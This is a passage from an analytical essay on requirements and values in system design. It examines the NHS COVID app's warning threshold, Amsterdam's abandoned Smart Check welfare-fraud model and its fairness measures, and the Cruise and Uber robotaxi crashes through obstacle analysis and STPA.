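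The risk threshold determined how many people the app warned. When developers lowered it in October 2020, warnings per infected user rose by a factor of 2.9, and the estimated number of cases prevented rose almost as much. Whoever chose the threshold was therefore settling a conflict of values between the health of people who might catch the virus and the freedom and income of people who probably didn't have it, even if the choice looked like a technical adjustment.

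In June and July 2021, as restrictions eased and infections rose, the app sent so many notices that newspapers wrote of a "pingdemic". *Perceptions of the Agency and Responsibility of the NHS COVID-19 App* describes how mistaken alerts led to ten days of isolation, which harmed people's income and well-being. Warnings also became less informative. Kendall and colleagues calculate that in May a warned user was 26 times as likely to report a positive test as a random person over 16 was to test positive. The ratio was later closer to two, mainly because the virus had become common everywhere. The number of phones with tracing switched on fell from 13.9 million to 10.6 million between late June and late September, possibly because of the notices.

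The app was meant to get infected people to isolate. As an unwanted side effect, many uninfected people also isolated, and the specification did not limit their number. On 16 August the government began advising fully vaccinated contacts to take a test instead of isolating. In the hierarchy, this change kept the norm that contacts should not spread the virus but replaced the requirement to isolate with a less burdensome one. Regular monitoring, as Umbrello and van de Poel propose, might have prompted the change sooner. Still, infections dropped steeply right after the wave of notices, and some researchers suspect that the notices helped.

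### Who chooses the values, and who settles conflicts

Batya Friedman and her colleagues listed thirteen values for information systems, including privacy, autonomy, trust and calmness. Other researchers prefer to start from what stakeholders say. Umbrello and van de Poel argue that a list can omit what matters in a particular place, while stakeholders may fail to put an important value into words, and the team may not have found the right people to ask. They suggest combining the two approaches and adding a list for AI. Aizenberg and van den Hoven take their top values from the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union. These values have a public mandate within the EU but less of one elsewhere.

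Consulting everybody is slow. The Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy* describes a workshop with van de Poel where participants considered letting a small group choose the values if it published its reasoning. This would have suited a pandemic, when nobody had time for months of meetings. Publishing the reasoning makes the choice visible, though people outside the group still can't change it.

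The ethical theory a team starts from also affects the answers. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, an empirical study, concludes that different ethical theories encourage different perspectives on the same technology, and recommends using several. Someone who adds up consequences will probably notice infections first, while someone who thinks about duties may notice consent.

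Van de Poel lists four strategies for handling conflicts between values. A team can weigh the values on a common scale, set a minimum for each, specify one of them differently, or invent a design that avoids the conflict. The move from isolation to testing is an example of specifying a value differently. Matching on the phone was an invention that came out of research at a group of universities. It removed much of the conflict between tracing and secrecy but could not remove the conflict between secrecy and research.

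For cases where stakeholders disagree, van de Poel mentions "value dams", features that some of them strongly oppose and that designers should therefore avoid, and "value flows", features that most people want. Stakeholders can also negotiate, but powerful parties can get a compromise that suits them at the expense of people who are absent. The method can show such an imbalance but cannot correct it, and would not have given the NHS more influence over Apple.

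### Critics, and the missing comparison

Value-sensitive design has drawn opposing criticisms. Manders-Huits argued in 2011 that it lacks a basis for saying which values are right. In 2012 Borning, who had helped to develop it, and Muller objected that it relied too much on supposedly universal values. Van de Poel replies that designers work among people who disagree about morality, so the method should not be tied to one moral theory. This is a fair answer to both criticisms, but it leaves a team without a rule for the hardest cases, where each side can give good reasons.

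Another objection is that values depend on how people use a technology. A voluntary app stops being voluntary when a restaurant requires it. Van de Poel accepts that design doesn't determine use, but points out that it makes some uses easier than others. For example, if an app never stores names, nobody can get them from it. *From design intentions to critical practice* (Pozzi and Tacq, 2024) questions the top-down approach of turning intended values into specifications. The upward test partly answers this criticism, since a team can start from an existing design and work out which values it serves.

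The method may also encourage a technical fix for a problem that needs something else. Aizenberg and van den Hoven discuss a robot that lifts patients out of bed. The robot can do the lifting, but a nurse who lifts a patient also builds the trust that makes the patient honest about symptoms. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) drew values such as authenticity and serenity from the two-week diaries of eight Korean Christians, then showed four imaginary AI prayer aids to 21 people. Many felt that the mere presence of AI made prayer less authentic, and the researchers conclude that designers should treat not using AI as a legitimate choice.

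It is still unknown whether the method leads to better systems than ordinary design. Kwon and colleagues cite a review that found more than 200 papers using it. But van de Poel, one of its main advocates, finds few good examples of teams that applied it to several values from start to finish and had the results evaluated. He also knows of no good way to validate that a finished design embodies the intended values. Comparing the two NHS apps doesn't answer the question, because they differed in technology and circumstances, and the later app's better privacy came with the Apple–Google system. A fair test would give several teams the same brief and have only some of them use the method. Meanwhile, the engineering standard IEEE 7000 has turned a similar approach into a set procedure.

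Sinlapanuntakul, Dangol and colleagues (2026) studied the earliest stage of design in *How Designers Envision Value-Oriented AI Design Concepts with Generative AI*. They asked 18 designers to pick one value each and spend 20 minutes inventing an AI product around it with the help of generative AI. The designers were better at spotting potential harms than at saying what it would mean to fulfil their value. All of them worked with a value in mind, so the study can't show what they would have done without one. It also did not use the full value-sensitive design method, which the researchers call contested and unevenly adopted. If the finding holds more widely, teams will find it easier to write constraints than objectives.

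## Amsterdam's algorithm for checking welfare applications

Amsterdam's welfare department tried to write down its constraints before complaints arose. From 2019 it developed Smart Check, a model to flag welfare applications for closer review. The department set requirements for fairness as well as accuracy, and asked benefit recipients to comment on the design. Smart Check still failed its trial in 2023, and the city abandoned it.

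Officials knew from earlier scandals what could go wrong. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a feature first published in MIT Technology Review, recounts several of them. The national government had used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. Over six years the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam had used a "Fraud Scorecard" that counted education, neighbourhood, parenthood and gender as risk factors. In 2023, reporters found that Rotterdam's fraud model was biased against women, parents and people whose first language was not Dutch. Rotterdam told them it had never run code to check for such bias.

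### What the city wanted

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators if something looks wrong. The investigators may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, sometimes unannounced, and payments can be held up in the meantime. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, said that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people".

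Smart Check was meant to take over the caseworker's first screening. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, gives three advantages the city expected. The model would be more effective than staff at telling which applications needed investigating. It would be more proportionate, meaning that fewer people would be investigated needlessly. And it would treat different groups equally. The city also wanted the model to be explainable, so that staff could see which data had led to a flag.

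These requirements were unusually good because someone could check them. The first three compare the model with the caseworkers it would replace, so the city had to measure how well the caseworkers did, which few organisations do. Officials also expected to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), they cared more about preventing debts than about catching as many fraudsters as possible, since anyone who receives too much has to repay it. *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024), an article in a Dutch law journal, describes the same aim as a shift from checks after payment to accurate decisions at the start.

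### Fifteen data points and a label

The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type developed at Microsoft Research. It calculates a separate score for each fact about an applicant and adds them up, so an official can see how much each fact contributed to the total. Smart Check used 15 facts, including the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which could stand in for ethnicity. An application that scored above 0.56 went to the enforcement department.

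As Meuwese and colleagues point out, an official could see how much someone's housing situation had added to the score, but the reason for that amount lay in statistics that even experts can find opaque. The city had justified choosing this type of model over less transparent ones, but had not explained why it needed machine learning at all or why it had not considered simple written rules.

Developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "worth investigating". *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, a technical analysis by journalists at Lighthouse Reports, notes that the city admitted this labelling was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with one group, the model could learn to do the same. The label also covered more than fraud, because an honest mistake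 on a form could make an application worth investigating.

When the model flagged an application, an enforcement officer first checked whether it really needed investigating. If it did, a second officer investigated and gave advice, and an employee of the income department made the decision. Staff had instructions and training to keep them from trusting the model too readily. Income staff could also refer an application that the model had not flagged.

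The city carried out several impact assessments before the pilot. A data protection impact assessment, which European law often requires, covered the use of personal records. The others were a human rights and algorithms impact assessment, known by its Dutch initials IAMA, an artificial intelligence impact assessment and a quick scan of information security. The city also followed a framework from the national audit office. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project. Meuwese and colleagues observe that assessments such as the IAMA include instructions for mapping the effects on people's rights, but leave the organisation to weigh those effects. Completing the assessments therefore does not settle whether a city should score people who ask for help.

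### Which kind of fairness

Like "protect privacy", "treat groups equally" is too vague to program directly. The city first had to choose which quantity should be equal across groups, and whether the algorithm counts as fair depends on that choice. The table gives Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of Smart Check.

| Measure | What it counts | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
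|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | Share of the group that the model flags | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Share of the group's flags that are wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Share of the whole group that the model flags wrongly | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Share flagged among people who need no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on three of these measures, but Dutch applicants fared worse on the false discovery rate, because a larger share of the flags on them were mistakes.

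Amsterdam chose the false positive share. Its officials had thought about what an unnecessary investigation does to people and wanted to spread that burden evenly. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the efficiency of the model more than its effect on vulnerable groups. That is a reasonable position, but it has a consequence that is easy to overlook. If w is the share of a group whose applications do need investigating, then

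false positive share = false positive rate × (1 − w)

The figures in the table imply that w was about 47% for Dutch and 60% for non-Dutch applicants. If the city had equalised the false positive share at 15%, the burden on each group as a whole would have been equal, but an applicant with nothing wrong in the application would have had a 28% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 37% chance if non-Dutch. The values of w also came from officials' judgement, so if officials had been too suspicious of foreigners, the measure would have hidden part of the harm.

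No adjustment could have made all four measures equal across groups. The false positive share is also the share of the group that the model flags multiplied by the false discovery rate. If two groups are equal on both of those, they have the same false positive share, and by the formula above their false positive rates differ whenever w differs, unless the model never flags anyone wrongly. A bad model can often improve on several measures at once, so Lighthouse Reports overstates the problem when it claims that reducing bias on one measure always increases it on another. But at some point somebody has to choose which measures to prioritize.

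### Two tests and a pilot

The city first ran the model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Human experts then rechecked the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The results, in May 2022, were poor. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

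The team had also checked the caseworkers for bias and found that they were biased in the other direction, wrongly picking out women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

Developers tried to correct this by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Suppose the data contain 100 non-Western applicants, 60 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 Western applicants, 40 of them labelled that way. If each of the 60 labelled non-Western applicants counts as 0.83 of a case and each of the other 40 as 1.25, both groups add up to about 50 cases. The Western applicants get the reverse weights, 1.25 for each of the 40 labelled and 0.83 for each of the other 60. Nationality is then no longer correlated with the label in the weighted data, so facts that indicate nationality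 are less useful to the model for predicting the label.

This worked on the chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, took the results as permission to continue.

The repair substantially widened the gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew too. The city told reporters that its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned officials in a letter that a correction for migrants as a whole could leave migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, worse off, and that such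 effects would be hard to detect.

The pilot ran from April to July 2023 according to the city's register, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 real applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation. It was meant to send fewer people to investigators than the old process had, but it sent more, and its flags were right about as often as the caseworkers' had been. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch nationals. Applicants with children also had a higher risk. Smart Check had therefore failed on effectiveness, proportionality and equal treatment.

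### Why the tests had looked better

The model flagged so many applications because its training data differed from ordinary practice. The training cases were ones that someone had already thought suspicious, so more than half had the label "worth investigating". In ordinary practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7%. A threshold that suits the first population is far too low for the second. For example, suppose a model flags 70% of the applications that need investigating and 30% of those that don't. If half of all applications need investigating, 30% of the flags are wrong. If only 7% do, the model flags 49 of every 1,000 applications correctly and 279 wrongly, so 85% of its flags are wrong. The pilot's error was of this kind, but less severe. In Jackson and Zave's terms, the developers had relied on a false domain assumption, that new applicants would resemble people whom the city had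 investigated before.

A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but it would not obviously have removed the new bias, which Lighthouse Reports finds harder to explain. Several things may have contributed. The reweighting was fitted to old cases and may have overcorrected for the people who applied in 2023. With 1,600 applications in all, each group probably had few enough wrong flags for chance to matter. Officials also decided which flags were wrong, and the groups with the most wrong flags in the pilot, women and Dutch nationals, were the ones caseworkers had wrongly picked out before, though that may be a coincidence.

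Because the model fully replaced the first screening during the pilot, nobody could also compare its bias with that of caseworkers judging the same applications. The outside analysis was limited too, because privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records. The journalists instead sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned totals. When the city re-ran parts of its own work, it could not reproduce all of its figures, though the overall findings stayed the same.

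### An objection to the purpose

City officials and critics disagreed about whether to run the experiment at all, not only about the model's errors. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body of benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. After two more meetings, it had persuaded the developers to use fewer variables and to remove some that could introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022, two months before the first test showed any bias, the Council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and that the city should stop it. It also argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

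The Council and the city were partly counting different things. The Council counted fraud, while the city was also looking for mistakes that could leave people in debt, and could argue that an early check protects the applicant. The national rules blur the distinction between fraud and mistakes by treating any breach of the duty to provide information as fraud, so an applicant who has made a mistake may not experience the check as protection.

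Anke van der Vliet, a Council member who has campaigned for welfare recipients since the 1970s, said, "We distrusted it from the start." She and other advocates thought the city was working on the wrong problem. They worried about benefits that lagged behind the cost of living, the need to document every small change in a person's circumstances, and officials who treated recipients with suspicion. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but never apply.

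No constraint on Smart Check could have met this objection. Even if it had given every group the same share of wrong flags on every measure and been right nine times out of ten, the city would still have been scoring everyone who asked for help in order to decide whom to suspect. Limits on the variables, the threshold or the gaps between groups would all have left that scoring in place. The Council would have been satisfied only if the city scored nobody, which would have meant not building Smart Check.

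Amsterdam was better equipped than most to measure fairness, having written its own Fairness Handbook in 2022, but better measurement would not have settled whether a difference between groups was justified. Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) examined fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights in TU/e's *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026). *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, an article in the university's magazine, Cursor, summarises her conclusion that these methods can measure a difference between groups but cannot determine whether there is a good reason for it. She adds that a model can satisfy an equality constraint in countless ways, many of which have little to do with why anyone wanted equality.

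De Koning doubted that the whole Council would ever have backed Smart Check. He thought there was too much emotion in the group and that its members feared another scandal. If he was right, the consultation could only improve a system that the people it was for did not want. A city web page, Open Research Amsterdam's *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*, presents the project as an example of citizen participation and credits the Council with "valuable input", but does not mention that the Council asked the city to stop.

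Survey evidence suggests that distrust like the Council's extends beyond a few activists. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* (2025) describes a survey of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain by researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and the Toulouse School of Economics. Participants chose between a human decision on benefits after a longer wait, such as eight weeks, and a faster AI decision with a 5 to 30 percent higher risk of wrongful refusal. Benefit recipients rejected the AI significantly more often than non-recipients did. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A right to appeal to a human official raised trust only slightly.

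Many of the British participants preferred a human caseworker even if the AI was just as fast and accurate. For someone who holds that view, no error rate would make the system acceptable, and the Council argued the same way. The surveys were about deciding on benefits, not screening applications for investigation, and included no Dutch recipients, so they can't show what most people on welfare in Amsterdam thought of Smart Check. But they give officials a reason to ask recipients directly, since people who have never claimed benefits are likely to misjudge their views.

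### The decision to stop

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about another year to refine the model. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The city had spent an estimated €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

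Deciding not to build is a proper result of requirements work, though project plans rarely allow for it. A team may find that no system it can make will meet the requirements in the real setting, that the people concerned reject the requirement itself, or that something other than software would meet the need better. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, recalled a colleague's suggestion that the money could have paid for staff to talk to people in person. Weerts raises a similar doubt about cost, and thinks preventing fraud might be better than detecting it. Financially, the project was a reasonable risk, since Smart Check would have earned back its development costs in about three months if it had delivered the projected €2.4 million a year.

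Amsterdam stopped for the first reason. Whether that counts as a success depends on what one thinks requirements are for.

There is a good case that the requirements worked. The city set out beforehand what the model had to achieve, tested it on closed cases and then on a limited number of live ones, and stopped within months when it fell short, whereas the childcare benefits algorithm had done harm for years. Nobody would have looked for bias in the pilot without the requirement on equal treatment, and if effectiveness had not been required too, people might have mistaken the extra investigations for diligence. The city also gave journalists its code and documents as soon as they asked, which is why outsiders know what went wrong.

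On the other reading, careful procedure helped a bad idea get further than it should have. About 20 months before the city stopped, the Council had given its reasons for stopping, but the city then tested the model on people applying for basic income support. City councillors learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. IJmker welcomed the "many protocols" but thought they obscured political questions that the city had never debated as policy, such as when profiling is justified. De Zwart thought the city had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still continued with something fundamentally wrong.

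The second reading is stronger than the outcome suggests. The requirements succeeded in testing whether Smart Check did its job, but they did not test whether the job was right. If the pilot had gone well, the city would probably have adopted the model, and the Council's objection would still have applied in full.

When the city stopped Smart Check, caseworkers went back to a process that the city's own figures had shown to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on it, called this "a bit like no decision". Van der Vliet agreed that the old process discriminated, and added that her group had always said so. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

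Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a letter to the city council drafted in 2024, concedes that the city cannot fully prevent bias because everyone has some. It announces a pilot that adds random checks to those that officials make on suspicion. If the random checks find faults as often as the others, officials' suspicions are a poor guide to where faults are. Random checks would also have given Smart Check's developers a random sample of cases, which they lacked.

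In the same letter, the city redefines the need. It acknowledges that in recent years it had emphasized checking whether applications were lawful. It now wants to treat an application as a request for help, distinguish deliberate abuse from honest mistakes, and reduce fines. Bodaar has ruled out using AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, but the city still uses algorithms for other decisions about people with little money. Since July 2025, one has helped select residents who qualify for relief from municipal taxes, according to the Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool*. Another handles requests from entrepreneurs for temporary income support. According to its entry in the Algorithm Register, it initially treats the applicant's answers as correct and compares them with other records, and the city grants about 5% of those requests without an employee reviewing them.

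## Robotaxis and the requirement to pull over

Amsterdam's developers learned from pilot statistics that new applicants did not resemble the people the city had investigated before. The makers of a driverless car may instead discover a false assumption through a crash.

The need behind robotaxis is safer roads. Cruise, a San Francisco robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, said it was motivated by the more than 40,000 deaths on US roads each year. A robotaxi carries passengers without a human driver, so its designers have to decide in advance what it should do when something goes wrong. The industry usually requires the car to reach a "minimal risk condition", a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. A car that stops in a traffic lane can block the street or be hit from behind, so Cruise's cars were meant to pull over after many kinds of collision.

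### The crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise commissioned the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse its worst crash and published a redacted version of the analysis in January 2024 (Cruise, 2024). At about 9:29 p.m., an empty Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan set off side by side from a green light in San Francisco. On the far side of the junction, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She passed through the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, and she tumbled over its bonnet and roof and landed in front of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

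| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car's software sends commands to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | It stops |
| 1.83 | It sets off again to pull over, with her underneath |
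| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

The car reached 7.7 mph while it dragged her. It stopped when it did only because her body's resistance made one wheel turn out of step with the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024). The woman survived with severe injuries.

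Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and Exponent disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably also have hit the woman. Koopman stresses that the car could have avoided her by braking the moment she landed in its lane. The car's software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision between them, but it checked only whether either would cross the car's path. Koopman and Exponent agree about the second movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without finding out what had happened.

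After a collision, Cruise's software estimated what the car had hit, where on the car and how hard, and then chose a response. It worked out the point of impact from tracking data recorded just before the collision. The woman lay so low and so close that the lidar, which measures distance with laser light, could detect only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side impact, which called for a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not accept it as a suitable place to stop.

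The software had also stopped identifying the object as a person. This made no difference, because after a collision it treated everything other than a vehicle as a person. The designers had thought more carefully about what the car might hit than about where the person might be afterward.

### What the design took for granted

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The car did what its designers had specified, so the error must be in what they assumed or required. The table sets this out using Zave and Jackson's rule. Cruise published no list of its assumptions, so the table lists the ones its design needed.

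| Part of the rule | On 2 October 2023 |
|---|---|
| Requirement | After a collision, the car comes to rest with as little further danger and disruption as possible |
| Specification | If the software records a frontal impact with a person, stop and stay; if it records a side impact, drive to the outermost lane and stop there |
| Assumption 1 | The last tracked position of a person shows where the car hit them |
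| Assumption 2 | Somebody hit by the side of the car is not underneath it |
| Assumption 3 | The map shows correctly which lane is outermost |

The requirement follows Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), which describes a manoeuvre meant "to minimize safety risks and other disruption to the extent possible after a collision". The first assumption failed, which was the root cause of the dragging. The third also failed, and with a correct map the car might have stayed where it was. The second was not tested because there was no side impact, but it is also doubtful, since a cyclist who falls against the side of a moving car can end up under its rear wheels.

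Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless systems and updated its collision detection. It reported that a car with the update would have stayed still on 2 October. The update corrects the first assumption for this kind of crash. Koopman would add a constraint that doesn't depend on which side of the car the software identifies as hit: before the car moves, there must be no doubt about where everyone nearby is, including anyone who may be under it. He also thinks the car should wait briefly for its remote assistants, contractors in Arizona who could see and hear through its cameras and microphones. They connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) lists two ways Cruise could have avoided the dragging entirely: waiting for remote confirmation or keeping a safety driver in the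 car.

Koopman also criticises the term "minimal risk condition". The industry standard that defines it does not require the risk to be minimal, and its definition refers only to the risk of a crash. Being out of traffic is therefore a proxy for being safe. It works when the main danger is another vehicle hitting the stopped car, but it does not protect someone already under the wheels.

### Pedestrians away from a crosswalk

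A test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car's human operator was streaming a television show on her phone. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to a reconstruction by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The car was then more than 100 metres away and could have stopped in well under half that distance.

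Uber's software predicted where an object would go partly from what kind of object it was. It generally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along the lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. It expected pedestrians near a crosswalk to cross, but assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians elsewhere. The system switched its label for Herzberg several times among vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not work out that she was moving steadily across the road.

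With 1.2 seconds left, the software calculated that she was in the car's path. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The car hit her at 39 mph.

Fortune (2019) quoted an earlier investigation document: "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians." According to the final NTSB report, which is more precise, the software could use a pedestrian's observed speed to predict a crossing between crosswalks, but only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian. It never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, so the missing goal and the changing labels have to be considered together.

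Uber's designers had, in effect, assumed that people obey the traffic rule on how to cross. Signs on the central reservation directed pedestrians to the crosswalk, but the nearest one was 380 feet away, and a pattern of red bricks on the reservation looked like a footpath leading to the road. The designers also included the one-second delay on the assumption that the operator was watching the road and would brake. Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars. After the crash, it changed the software to keep an object's history when the label changes, and to brake as hard as allowed even when a collision is unavoidable.

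### Goals and obstacles

Obstacle analysis, van Lamsweerde's remedy for the handbrake that released itself, can find such assumptions before a crash reveals them. It starts from a goal model. In *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, van Lamsweerde and Letier build this model by splitting a goal into subgoals that together are enough to achieve it, until each subgoal can be assigned to one agent, which may be a program, a device or a person. Subgoals assigned to the new software become part of the specification, and the rest become assumptions.

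One of their examples is an ambulance service. For every call, an ambulance able to arrive within 11 minutes should set off within 3. This requires that staff file the incident, allocate an ambulance and mobilise that ambulance. Van Lamsweerde and Letier argue that first drafts of such goals are usually too ideal. The caller may give a confused location, or the nearest free vehicle may be too far away. They call a condition of this kind an obstacle, meaning something undesirable but possible that stands in the way of a goal. If G is the goal, O the obstacle and Dom the known facts about the setting, then

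O ∧ Dom ⊨ ¬G

where ¬ means "not". O must also be consistent with Dom, because an obstacle that can never occur needs no remedy. To find obstacles, engineers negate the goal and work backwards, asking what could make the negation true. They then judge how likely and how serious each one is. They can weaken the goal, add a new goal that prevents or softens the obstacle, or give the task to a different agent.

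Suppose Cruise's engineers had tried this on the goal of pulling over, with an invented limit of 60 seconds:

Collision ⇒ ◊≤60s OutOfTraffic

The symbol ◊≤60s means "at some time within the next 60 seconds", so the line states that after any collision the car is out of traffic within a minute. The negation is that the car is still in traffic a minute after a collision. Working backwards from that, the engineers would find useful causes such as a burst tyre, a van parked at the kerb or a missing lane in the map. The method would miss the woman under the car on 2 October, because negating a goal reveals only ways to fail at it, and the car was on its way to achieving this one.

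The purpose of pulling over is to prevent further harm to anyone after a collision. The engineers would have found a case like hers only if they had started from that goal, one level above the requirement to pull over. The table splits the goal into four subgoals and negates each.

| Subgoal | Obstacle | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| The software locates everyone the car may have hit | A person is too low or too close for the sensors | Add sensors under the car; if the software loses track of a person nearby, assume they are underneath |
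| The car moves only when nobody is touching it or in its way | The software records a side impact when the person is underneath | Stay still until a human confirms that nobody is there |
| The car stops where other vehicles are unlikely to hit it | The map is wrong, or the kerb is blocked | Check the map against the cameras; accept a worse place and switch on the hazard lights |
| Injured people get help quickly | Everyone assumes that someone else has called an ambulance | Make remote staff call one after any collision that may have injured someone |

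The last row also comes from the crash. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors alerted them.

The change in the second row leads to a new goal:

PersonPossiblyHit ⇒ Stationary W ConfirmedClear

W means "unless", so once the car may have hit a person, it stays still until someone confirms that the space around and under it is clear. The old goal must be weakened to avoid conflicting with this one, so it now applies only to collisions that cannot have involved a person.

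The new goal gives a task to remote staff, so the engineers have to negate it too. The car may have no phone signal, or the staff may misunderstand what they see. The first clip that Cruise's car sent to Arizona lasted three seconds and showed the collision but nothing after it. Too many cars may also request help at once. Each answer can create another obstacle, and the engineers stop when they judge the remaining obstacles rare or mild enough to accept, a decision about risk that cannot be derived by logic.

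System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with the losses that analysts want to prevent. The analysts then draw a diagram of who controls what, from regulators and managers down to the software and the wheels. For each command in the diagram, they ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. Asking when it would be dangerous to give the command "start pulling over" leads almost directly to "when somebody is under the car", and the analysts don't have to assume that any part has failed.

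STPA is better suited to harm done by a manoeuvre that works as intended. Obstacle analysis is better at showing which requirement to rewrite, because each obstacle is attached to a goal. Both work well for a robotaxi's behaviour after a collision, since its designers have written a short list of responses to examine. The list is much longer for AI agents that choose how to reach their goals. Both methods also depend on what people write down at the start, so neither will identify a delayed fire engine as a loss if nobody has listed it as one.

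### Fire engines, school buses and dark traffic lights

Koopman describes tension between Cruise and San Francisco, well before the crash, over robotaxis that delayed emergency crews and clogged the streets. In August 2023, a week after the state approved an expansion of paid rides, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. Regulators asked the company to reduce its fleet. Koopman says one can imagine that criticism of stranded cars led the designers to make the car move off so quickly after a collision. If he is right, a rule meant to protect people from blocked streets contributed to the injuries of the person trapped under the car.

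In October 2023 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Cruise after two reports of crashes involving pedestrians. It had also found two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since had similar trouble with school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop sign, because children may run across the road. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted about twenty illegal passes, some of them after Waymo had updated its software to prevent them. Waymo recalled the software in December 2025, and the NTSB began its own investigation the following month.

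Nobody was hurt in those incidents, so a company that mainly tracked its collisions could underestimate them. A driver who passes a stopped bus at the wrong moment has failed to allow for a child who might have been there. The law requires drivers to make that allowance even when the road looks clear.

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across a large part of the city, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic. According to the company, its cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. So many requests arrived at once that the answers came late. The procedure worked for one broken traffic light because it assumed that requests from different cars would arrive at different times, but a power cut makes them arrive together. The same obstacle appeared above, when the decision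 to move after a collision passed to remote staff. A company that requires remote confirmation for safety has to plan for it.

### What crash rates can show

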